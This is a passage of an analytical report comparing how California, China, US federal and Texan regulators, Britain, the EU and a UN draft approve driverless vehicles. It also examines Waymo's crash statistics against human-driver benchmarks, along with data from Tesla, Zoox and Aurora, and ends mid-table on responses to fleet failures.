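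The new rules also end California's ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, so developers of driverless trucks can now apply. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that a truck developer must drive 200,000 of its million test miles in the state, and that heavy passenger vehicles are still generally prohibited.

The mileage minimum ensures that a company has run a real test programme, but it would identify only a very dangerous vehicle. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 in 50,000 miles. A car with no injury crashes over that distance could still have a rate of up to 60 per million miles at 95% confidence, 16 times the human figure. For a truck, 500,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above 6 per million, and 20 trucks each driving 500 miles a day would finish a phase in 50 days.

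The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case. According to Covington, the safety case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV will evaluate its substance, with help from outside experts if necessary. Some commenters objected that the requirement went beyond the usual industry definition of a safety case, such as UL 4600's, but the DMV kept it.

Before it grants a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of a crash, injury or death. The rules don't define that term, so the DMV's staff must make much the same judgement as Waymo's Safety Board, which also has no published threshold. The staff know less about the software than Waymo does, but their jobs don't depend on the launch.

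A permit covers a particular kind of operation. Covington lists seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, from a new automation level to different days of operation. A modification can require more test miles and an updated safety case. This makes it harder for a company to use evidence gathered on easy roads to justify driving elsewhere.

The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or permitted weather without shutting it down, as it did in November when it ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off freeways. If the DMV finds an unreasonable risk, it can suspend or withdraw the permit. In 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

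To carry paying passengers, a company needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Levin reports in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that Zoox would need permits from both the commission and the DMV for a paid service. The commission distinguishes between rides with and without a driver, and between free and paid rides. It requires a passenger safety plan for driverless rides. The DMV's revision did not change these requirements.

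The revised rules may not last in their present form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a union, vowed to challenge them in court, and that some state and federal politicians promised to overturn them. A few design requirements, such as an external sign that the ADS is driving, may also conflict with federal authority over vehicle equipment.

China also issues permits in stages, but city governments run most of the process under national rules. Rules from 2021 allow a company to carry passengers or goods in a "demonstration" after at least 240 hours or 1,000 km (about 620 miles) of road testing in the area with no at-fault crashes. Beijing then moved the safety operator from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally to a remote post. Transport ministry guidelines from 2023 require a city's consent before a robotaxi runs with nobody aboard,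 and at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. Waymo has one remote assistant for about every 43 vehicles. At the Chinese ratio, operators can watch vehicles closely, so a robotaxi with no one inside may still be under supervision.

### Self-declaration in the United States

The US federal government regulates vehicles but has no standard for how an automated driving system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards and require a recall.

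A self-driving vehicle that has the required human controls needs no NHTSA approval, as Insurance Journal (2026) explains. This applies to most robotaxis and driverless trucks now on American roads, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A company can therefore remove the driver from a converted car without asking NHTSA, but it needs an exemption to remove the brake pedal as well, even though no one would use the pedal.

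Checking compliance after the fact can be slow, as it was with Zoox's robotaxi. Zoox had stated that the vehicle met all applicable standards. NHTSA inspected two of the vehicles and told Zoox in December 2024 that it had found multiple apparent violations of the standards. Zoox applied in June 2025 for an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle, and NHTSA granted it that August on the condition that Zoox remove or cover its statements of compliance.

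That exemption did not allow Zoox to charge for rides. In July 2026, NHTSA granted a commercial exemption, which allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* lists eight standards from which Zoox is partly exempt, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers. No company had received a commercial exemption for an autonomous passenger vehicle before. General Motors applied in 2018 and 2022 but withdrew both petitions.

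The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Zoox had not supplied detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, complained of "lots of promises" with no data behind them (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

The grant notice contains a legal answer to this objection, though NHTSA may not have meant it as one. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency notes that there are no performance requirements for an ADS that replaces a human driver, and that it has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance when it decides on an exemption. The legal test is whether the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. For example, NHTSA can compare the stopping distance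 of a car without a brake pedal with that of an ordinary car, but this doesn't show whether the software will detect a pedestrian in time to brake.

The answer is sound but incomplete. NHTSA can still consider how the vehicle drives, because it must also find that an exemption is in the public interest. For that finding, NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* suggests that applicants describe their safety case, test mileage, performance thresholds and any outside assessments. This is close to what Advocates wanted. But the guidance is not binding, and NHTSA can keep confidential material out of the public file, so a company may persuade the agency with evidence that its critics never see.

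NHTSA relies on conditions that it can change as the service grows. It issues an "operational authorisation" along with the exemption, publishes it, and can later approve new locations or capabilities. The transport union federation TTD had asked NHTSA to reject Zoox's application or, failing that, to review every change to the ODD in advance. The authorisations partly meet the second request. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox must disclose crashes and inappropriate stops, keep all its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where the vehicles run. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. Anyone can petition it to do so.

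These conditions may be temporary. Sidley reports that NHTSA is revising all eight of the standards, seven of them through rules specifically for vehicles with ADS. NHTSA says in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes updating its standards. A company that no longer needs an exemption would not be subject to the conditions attached to it. Axios reported in August that Tesla had not applied for an exemption for its Cybercab and was counting on the revisions, although Levin wrote that the car would need an approval similar to Zoox's.

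Morrison expects the first federal standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The three-year research partnership that is supposed to inform them began only in July 2026. Even under those standards, developers would certify their own compliance, according to Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026).

A bill in Congress, HR 7390, would require developers to write a safety case. In Land Line's *Expanding autonomous company wants to skip eight safety rules*, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truck drivers, objects that the government would not have to verify the case and might never receive it. The association has an obvious interest in keeping drivers in trucks, but its objection is good. The Nimrod also had a safety case, which failed because nobody checked it properly.

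Federal law leaves driving largely to the states, so a company's obligations change when it crosses a state line. Texas used to require no permit for driverless vehicles. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company needs authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run them commercially. It must declare that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails, and that they meet federal standards or have an exemption. It must also give the authorities a plan for first responders. The state doesn't require a set number of test miles or judge a safety case, but it can restrict, suspend or cancel the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

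Tesla's expansion shows how much state rules matter. By mid-November 2026, it had about 1,500 robotaxis registered in Texas, while its Bay Area rides still had a safety driver. To remove that driver under California's new rules, Tesla would have to complete a driverless testing phase and submit a safety case, whereas in Texas it could rely on its own judgement of the evidence.

There is a reasonable case for the Texan approach, because state officials may not find a flaw that the company's engineers have missed, and a permit can make a vehicle look safer than it is. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones even though California had approved the service. But Texas has less information with which to stop a bad launch, so its main safeguard takes effect only after the vehicles have proved dangerous.

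### Approval before use in Europe

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving before anyone can use it that way. The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, under safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If nobody inside is expected to take over, the service also needs a licensed operator to deal with matters such as breakdowns.

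The government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026, under a separate permit for automated passenger services, and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. A service resembling a taxi also needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Local officials can therefore block a service that national officials consider safe, a power that Texas cities do not have.

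The European Union approves the ADS as part of the vehicle type, as it does brakes or lights. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles that work in a set area, such as robotaxis, or on a set route between hubs, such as some trucks. A national approval authority, usually with a specialist testing organisation, examines the manufacturer's safety analysis, runs its own tests and audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design through to operation. As adopted in 2022, the regulation was limited to small series, which for passenger cars meant 1,500 vehicles of a type per year.

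Unlike the other authorities described here, the EU suggests a numerical target, in a note to its regulation, of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The target is indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice. At an average of 25 mph, the target equals one death per 250 million miles, or about 2.7 times as many miles per death as the American average in 2013. A manufacturer could not prove that it met the target by test driving before launch, because 95% confidence would require 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. The authority can still compare the target with the manufacturer's own estimate of residual risk.

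EU approval alone does not entitle a company to open a service, because national governments decide where automated vehicles may drive and who may operate them. A robotaxi approved in one country may therefore have to wait for permission in another.

A proposed United Nations regulation would extend much of this approach beyond Europe. A UN working party agreed a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on it in June. A UN regulation enters into force some months after a successful vote, and only in the countries that apply it.

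The draft requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system and a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. The approval authority audits the management system, assesses the safety case, and checks the vehicle in track and road tests. The manufacturer must also report on the vehicle's performance in service. Because the authority assesses the safety case as well as auditing the company, it can question the claims about a particular vehicle. A parallel text sets out similar requirements for countries that use self-certification, such as the United States, where no authority would have to approve the vehicle first.

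### Who judges the evidence

The table compares the permissions needed to operate a vehicle without a human driver. Under most of them, the safety case is not public, even where an authority has read it.

| System | Who judges the evidence | When | What the public can see | Who can withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, vehicle permits | The DMV, with outside experts if needed | Before each stage and after specified changes | Notice before a deployment permit | The DMV |
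| California, passenger permits | The Public Utilities Commission | Before driverless passenger service | Applications and passenger safety plans | The commission |
| China | Mainly city authorities, under national rules | Before each stage | Varies by city; usually the permit, not the evidence | The authorities that granted it |
| US federal standards | The manufacturer | Before sale; NHTSA may check later | Recalls and many investigation documents | No prior permission to withdraw; NHTSA can require a recall |
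| US federal exemption | NHTSA | Before commercial use and when the conditions change | Application without confidential parts, decision and conditions | NHTSA |
| Texas | The company | Before commercial driverless use | Which companies have authorisation | The Texas DMV |
| Britain, full system planned for 2027 | The national government | Before use | A register of authorised vehicles | The national government |
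| European Union | A national approval authority | Before the vehicle type goes on sale | The approval, but not the full evidence | The approval authority; national governments control where vehicles operate |
| UN draft regulation | A national approval authority | Before the vehicle type goes on sale | The regulation's requirements, but not the full evidence | The approval authority |

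## Checking the safety record after the driver has left

Once a fleet runs without drivers, its crash rate begins to show whether the company was right to remove them. Waymo approves releases through its safety case, then uses the road record to check that approval process. Comparing the fleet with human drivers requires only the number of crashes and miles for each, but most of the work is making the two crash counts comparable.

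### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving driving automation. The order applies if the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. At first it covered any physical contact with the vehicle, according to *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Human drivers report much less. NHTSA estimates that they don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, and an even larger share of crashes without injuries.

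Raw counts from the order therefore make a fleet look less safe than it is. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records. But in 41% of the collisions with vehicles and objects that Waymo has reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that companies now have to report any other crash only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, involved a single vehicle, or began with the ADS vehicle striking something. A company must therefore report a light bump its car gives another car, but not always one its car receives. This rule helps NHTSA find defects, but no human crash data follow it, so Waymo has stopped comparing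 its total crash rate with a human one.

The federal files can also mislead researchers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "none" for 2021 to 2024 therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one non-Waymo crash. Towing is a poor sign of severity because fleet operators also collect cars that are barely damaged but cannot resume driving. The ADS vehicle alone was towed in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle in only 159.

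### Waymo's record to June 2026

Of Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The table shows the crash counts implied by Waymo's published percentages, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Reduction |
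|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8%. Those figures are consistent with 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The city percentages are consistent with one of the three crashes happening in Phoenix and the other two in San Francisco.

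Three crashes is a small number, so chance matters. The exact Poisson method gives the range of long-run averages that could plausibly have produced it. If the average over this distance were 8.77, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer crashes, and if it were 0.62, only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, against 58 expected. Waymo's human benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for chance to explain the difference.

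Infobae notes that Waymo's mileage is marginal beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, and that this limits direct comparison. Waymo's lower mileage limits the range of situations in its record, but the size of the gap has almost no effect on statistical precision. As Waymo points out, the uncertainty comes from the small number of crashes in the smaller group. Once the human data exceed about 100 million miles, adding billions more hardly changes the confidence intervals.

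The trend deserves more suspicion. Waymo's figures to December 2025 show 35 fewer serious crashes than expected over 170.7 million miles, a 92% reduction. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer to the end of March, a 94% reduction. Both imply three actual crashes, the same number as in the latest data. Waymo thus appears to have driven 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance.

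Waymo's method could miss recent serious or fatal crashes. Waymo requests a police report for each crash that it reported to NHTSA as serious or fatal, and includes the crash if police recorded a serious injury or a death. If the police report has not arrived by the time of publication, Waymo marks the crash as "unknown". Crashes that Waymo reported with unknown severity may never be checked. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13817*, a copy of a federal report, describes one such crash in Tempe, Arizona, in January 2026, in which a car ran a red light at high speed and hit a Waymo car waiting in a queue.

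If Waymo had missed three serious crashes in this way, its total would double to six, and the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%. Missing a few cases would therefore lower the estimate without changing the conclusion.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts from police crash records and state mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It then makes several adjustments, and each could bias the result.

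The simplest check is whether the robotaxi and human crash rates use the same unit. In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that collides with someone after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but would look twice as dangerous if compared with the human rate of crashes per mile. Waymo correctly counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

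To match police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was legally parked. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits someone else, Waymo does not count the crash. Police records omit equivalent crashes involving human drivers, but robotaxis may well stop in odd places more often than people do, so this exclusion could make Waymo's cars look safer than they are.

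Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, by weighting the human crash rate in each small area by its own miles there. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. They do a fifth of their driving in the centre, so their average is 2.8. For a robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre, the adjusted benchmark is 4.8. If the fleet has 1.4 crashes per million miles, its rate is 50% below the human average and 71% below the adjusted benchmark.

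The weighting is reasonable, but it has a large effect in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before correcting for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. They used the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, and did not weight it towards the streets where Waymo drives, which probably explains much of the difference. Against their benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate was still 76% below the human rate, compared with 90% in Waymo's analysis.

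The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis drive more at those hours than people do, the human benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but nobody has published the mileage needed to turn those shares into crash rates.

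Waymo assumes that police miss 32% of human drivers' crashes involving injuries of any severity, a national estimate, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. If people in Waymo's cities report a larger share of injuries than average, this correction overstates the human crash rate. Without any correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look worse by comparison, since its own reporting is more complete.

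Waymo leaves freeways out of the benchmark because its fleet has driven few miles there. People usually crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, so including freeways would have made the benchmark crash rate unfairly low for a fleet that stayed off them. Any freeway miles in Waymo's own total would make its rate look slightly too good.

Infobae reports the objection that Waymo's advantage comes mainly from automatic emergency braking, an example of the "risk subsidy" that comes with newer cars. Waymo replies that such braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. It would therefore prevent about an eighth of all crashes, far less than the 82% reported for Waymo. The insurer Swiss Re tested the objection more directly by comparing Waymo with recent cars, as described below.

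### Empty cars

A human-driven car always contains at least one person who can be hurt, while a robotaxi often travels empty between customers. Teoh and colleagues found that the Waymo vehicle was empty in 31 of 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Jang found that, among the more serious crashes of driverless vehicles, 14% of those with an empty vehicle injured someone, compared with 44% of those with an occupied one. For human drivers, the share was 66%. Jang estimated that empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human-driven vehicles.

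Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. This is a strong reply, because crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82% below the benchmark, and empty cars cannot explain that difference. Having fewer people aboard also means fewer people are hurt, which is a benefit, though Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic from empty cars could reduce or reverse it. At Waymo's current injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before total injury crashes rose.

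The next table recalculates Waymo's injury figures, changing one assumption after another, always to Waymo's disadvantage. The allowance for newer cars comes from Swiss Re's injury claims, and the allowance for empty cars comes from Jang's shares.

| Assumption | Waymo injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 183 | 696 | 74% |
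| Human drivers also have newer cars, with 20% fewer injury crashes | 183 | 557 | 67% |
| Every Waymo car also has someone aboard | 285 | 557 | 49% |

The last line is rough because it mixes data from different sources. It is also deliberately harsh, because human drivers do leave injuries unreported. Even so, about half of the reduction remains. Eliminating the rest would take another error about as large as all of these combined, such as a benchmark that gives far too much weight to dangerous streets.

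### Deaths, and crashes that someone else caused

The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if there had been none, a fleet with the human death rate would have had a 5.2% chance of matching that record, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

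The national rate is a poor match, however, because it measures deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and it includes freeways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would be involved in fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

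At least two people died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in these cities before July 2026. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit a legally stopped Waymo car in San Francisco, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. SegmentFault describes a six-car pile-up that killed one person and injured five.

The second death was in Tempe in September 2025. According to the federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713*, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) gives the company's account, in which another driver hit the motorcyclist less than a second later and fled.

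If human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes over the same distance, an equally safe driverless fleet would have about a 6% chance of having two or fewer. The best estimate is a two-thirds reduction in fatal crashes, but the 95% interval runs from a 96% reduction to a 21% increase. The answer should become clearer fairly soon, because human drivers covering the fleet's 4 million miles a week would be in a fatal crash about once every 11 weeks.

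Under Waymo's own rules, both deaths count among its three serious crashes, even though another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car each time. The company counts every crash regardless of fault and classifies it by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence of impacts. According to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a driver in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian in July 2026, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo car. If the police record a serious injury, the next update will show Waymo's first serious crash in Los Angeles. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a similar case in Dallas in August, in which a man died after a car hit him and knocked him into the path of a Waymo vehicle. Dallas is not yet among the five cities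 in the comparison.

Counting these crashes is consistent with the human benchmark, which also includes blameless drivers. It also avoids relying on Waymo to judge its own fault, and it captures harm from driving that is legal but surprises other people. Researchers can still assess responsibility separately. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was probably the main contributor in 5 of the 64 more serious crashes and possibly in another 5.

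The results by crash type show a similar pattern. Waymo had 12 airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 241 expected for human drivers, and no single-vehicle airbag crashes, compared with 54 expected. The reductions were smaller for front-to-rear airbag crashes (34 against 57 expected) and head-on ones (9 against 13). An ADS can avoid running a red light or leaving the road, but it can do little to avoid being hit from behind while waiting in a queue.

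### Studies by Waymo, Swiss Re and outsiders

Waymo staff led the peer-reviewed studies behind these methods. The larger study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), divided the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers.

| Study | Waymo's driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers | Links to Waymo |
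|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rates, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes; 55% fewer police-reported crashes | Led by Waymo staff |
| Crash types, 2025 | 56.7 million | 91% fewer airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | Led by Waymo staff |
| Swiss Re's first study, 2024 | 3.8 million | 76% fewer property damage claims; no injury claims | Written jointly with Waymo staff |
| Swiss Re's second study | 25 million | 88% fewer property damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims | Carried out with Waymo |
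| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes | Independent, but uses Waymo's mileage |

Swiss Re counted liability claims, which people make when they hold someone else responsible for a loss, instead of using police records. A Waymo car that is hit from behind will seldom lead to a successful claim against Waymo, so this method comes closer to measuring fault. Swiss Re's second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. By implication, these newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars as a whole, so vehicle age explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

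Teoh and colleagues provide the most useful outside check. They read the narratives of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, from all companies, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They judged that only 22% of the crashes would have been reported, including the "maybes". Waymo had 64 of these in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a 68% reduction, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

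Teoh and colleagues' judgement of which crashes were reportable is subjective, and the narratives come from the operators. As a check, they looked in the federal data for signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable. They left seven Waymo crashes with injuries of unknown severity out of the injury comparison. If such cases count as injuries for both Waymo and human drivers, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 81% to about 75%.

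The results vary by city: reportable crashes were 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 3% above it in Austin, where there were only two crashes. Waymo also had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers did, but that figure is based on three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo's much larger data set to June 2026 includes nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

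Jang compared the mix of crash types rather than their frequency, which requires no mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and those in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. These findings are consistent with the mileage-based studies, but they cannot show how often the vehicles crash, and most of the driverless crashes in the sample involved Waymo vehicles.

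Most of this research follows, or at least cites, the RAVE checklist ("Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation"), a list of recommended practices for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. These include matching the definition of a crash, the roads and the reporting rules for both groups. The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, which can mislead. Increases from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash and from 250,000 to 500,000 are both gains of 250,000 miles, but the first reduces the crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%.

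The checklist's lead author, John Scanlon, works for Waymo, which used the checklist to assess its own study. That does not make the recommendations wrong, and Teoh and colleagues endorse the one about reconciling reporting rules. But a study can follow every recommendation and still depend on a questionable benchmark, so the checklist is most useful for showing readers which choices to examine.

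### What the averages leave out

Waymo also chooses which results to display. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from its safety page but kept them in the downloadable files, saying that police in California record too few minor crashes for a fair comparison between cities. The reason is credible, but this was also the measure on which Waymo's advantage had been smallest in the 7.1-million-mile study. IIHS has since put that advantage at 68%, compared with 55% in the earlier study.

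Publishing the underlying data makes such choices easier to challenge. Anyone can match Waymo's list of crashes to the federal reports, and in January 2025 the company corrected eight cases it had wrongly listed as having no injury. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute said in a comment Waymo published that the consistency of the results across cities is evidence of their strength.

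Koopman told Infobae that combined safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. He is right about what the figures omit, since a car that blocks a fire engine or drives into a construction zone adds nothing to the injury rate unless it hits someone. A low injury rate is still valuable, but companies should publish the other measures too. Waymo already tracks how often its cars get stuck.

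Another limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore apply to the places and conditions where the cars have driven, none of which has much snow.

They also apply only to Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared several groups of drivers in San Francisco. Driverless Waymo cars had a lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers, while driverless Cruise cars had a significantly higher one. Cruise's record could not have been predicted from Waymo's alone, even though both companies had permission to operate in the same city.

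### Tesla, Zoox and Aurora

IIHS complained in July 2026 that most companies do not report how many miles their autonomous vehicles drive, so their crash rates cannot be calculated, KIRO 7 reported. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, so Waymo provides its mileage figures voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, with supervised and driverless miles separated. They also want crash reports to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, and to include one clearly marked record per crash. They write that their own method cannot keep up because three people cannot keep reading every narrative as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system was not good enough for monitoring a large expansion.

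Tesla has published more data than most of the others, but only as totals. By mid-October 2026, it claimed its cars had driven 3.1 million miles without staff aboard, with nobody injured. Human drivers would have had about ten injury crashes over that distance at Waymo's Austin benchmark of 3.25 per million miles. Having none would rule out a rate above about one per million miles, at 95% confidence. If Tesla counts injuries as Waymo does, including minor ones alleged by other people and those in crashes that others caused, this is good evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in similar conditions.

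That is a big assumption, because no outsider has confirmed Tesla's mileage or its definition of an injury, and the benchmark reflects the streets where Waymo drives. The distance is also too short to assess serious injuries, since human drivers would have averaged only about half a serious crash over the same distance. Tesla's earlier record is even harder to interpret. Transport Topics' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) reports nine crashes in six months of 2025, when the cars still had monitors. Without the miles driven and the severity of each crash, that count doesn't show how safe the cars were.

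Zoox reported 53 crashes between 2021 and 2024, and Teoh and colleagues judged that ten of them were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police. They did not calculate a crash rate because Zoox had not released the mileage they needed. The 3 million miles that Zoox cited in 2026 would help only if the company broke them down by city, year and whether anyone was supervising. Zoox also carries riders in Las Vegas, for which Waymo has published no benchmark for human drivers. The crash reports that NHTSA now requires as a condition of Zoox's exemption should help, provided that Zoox also publishes its mileage.

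Aurora has no settled benchmark. The human crash rates that Waymo compares itself with are for passenger vehicles on city streets, but Aurora runs heavy trucks on freeways. A fair comparison would require the crash rate of human truck drivers on the same freeways, in the same weather and at the same times of day. Aurora would also have to publish its mileage separately for trips with an observer in the driver's seat and trips with an empty cab. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether its driverless trucks crash more or less often than trucks with drivers.

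## Responding when a driverless fleet fails

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. An injury crash rate doesn't count violations that hurt nobody, so a developer needs other ways to learn that its safety case no longer holds. It must then decide whether the vehicles can stay on the road while engineers look for the cause.

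### How a developer learns of a failure

A safety performance indicator can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt if it measures the right thing. For example, a developer could track the share of stopped school buses that its cars pass illegally. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo sets targets of this kind, per encounter or per mile, for the traffic rules it prioritizes.

Suppose a developer predicts one illegal pass for every 10,000 stopped buses, and its fleet meets 50,000 of them a month. The developer should expect about five illegal passes a month. If the prediction were right, twelve or more would happen in only about one month in 180, so a month with twelve is good evidence that the prediction was wrong.

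But a car that wrongly classifies a bus as having finished loading may log nothing unusual when it drives off. Staff therefore also have to review samples of ordinary driving and take outside complaints seriously.

Outsiders exposed several of Waymo's problems. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September 2025. NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving 2 million miles a week had probably done the same thing before. The Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) reports that police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn the same month and contacted the company because there was no driver to ticket. A California law due to take effect in July 2026 lets police report such violations to the DMV, so the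 regulator will not have to rely on the company to report them.

### Choosing a response

The table suggests when each response makes sense.

| Response | When to use it | What to show before returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the software while service continues | The fault is rare and could cause only minor harm | The new release handles the original event and many variations, and is no worse elsewhere |
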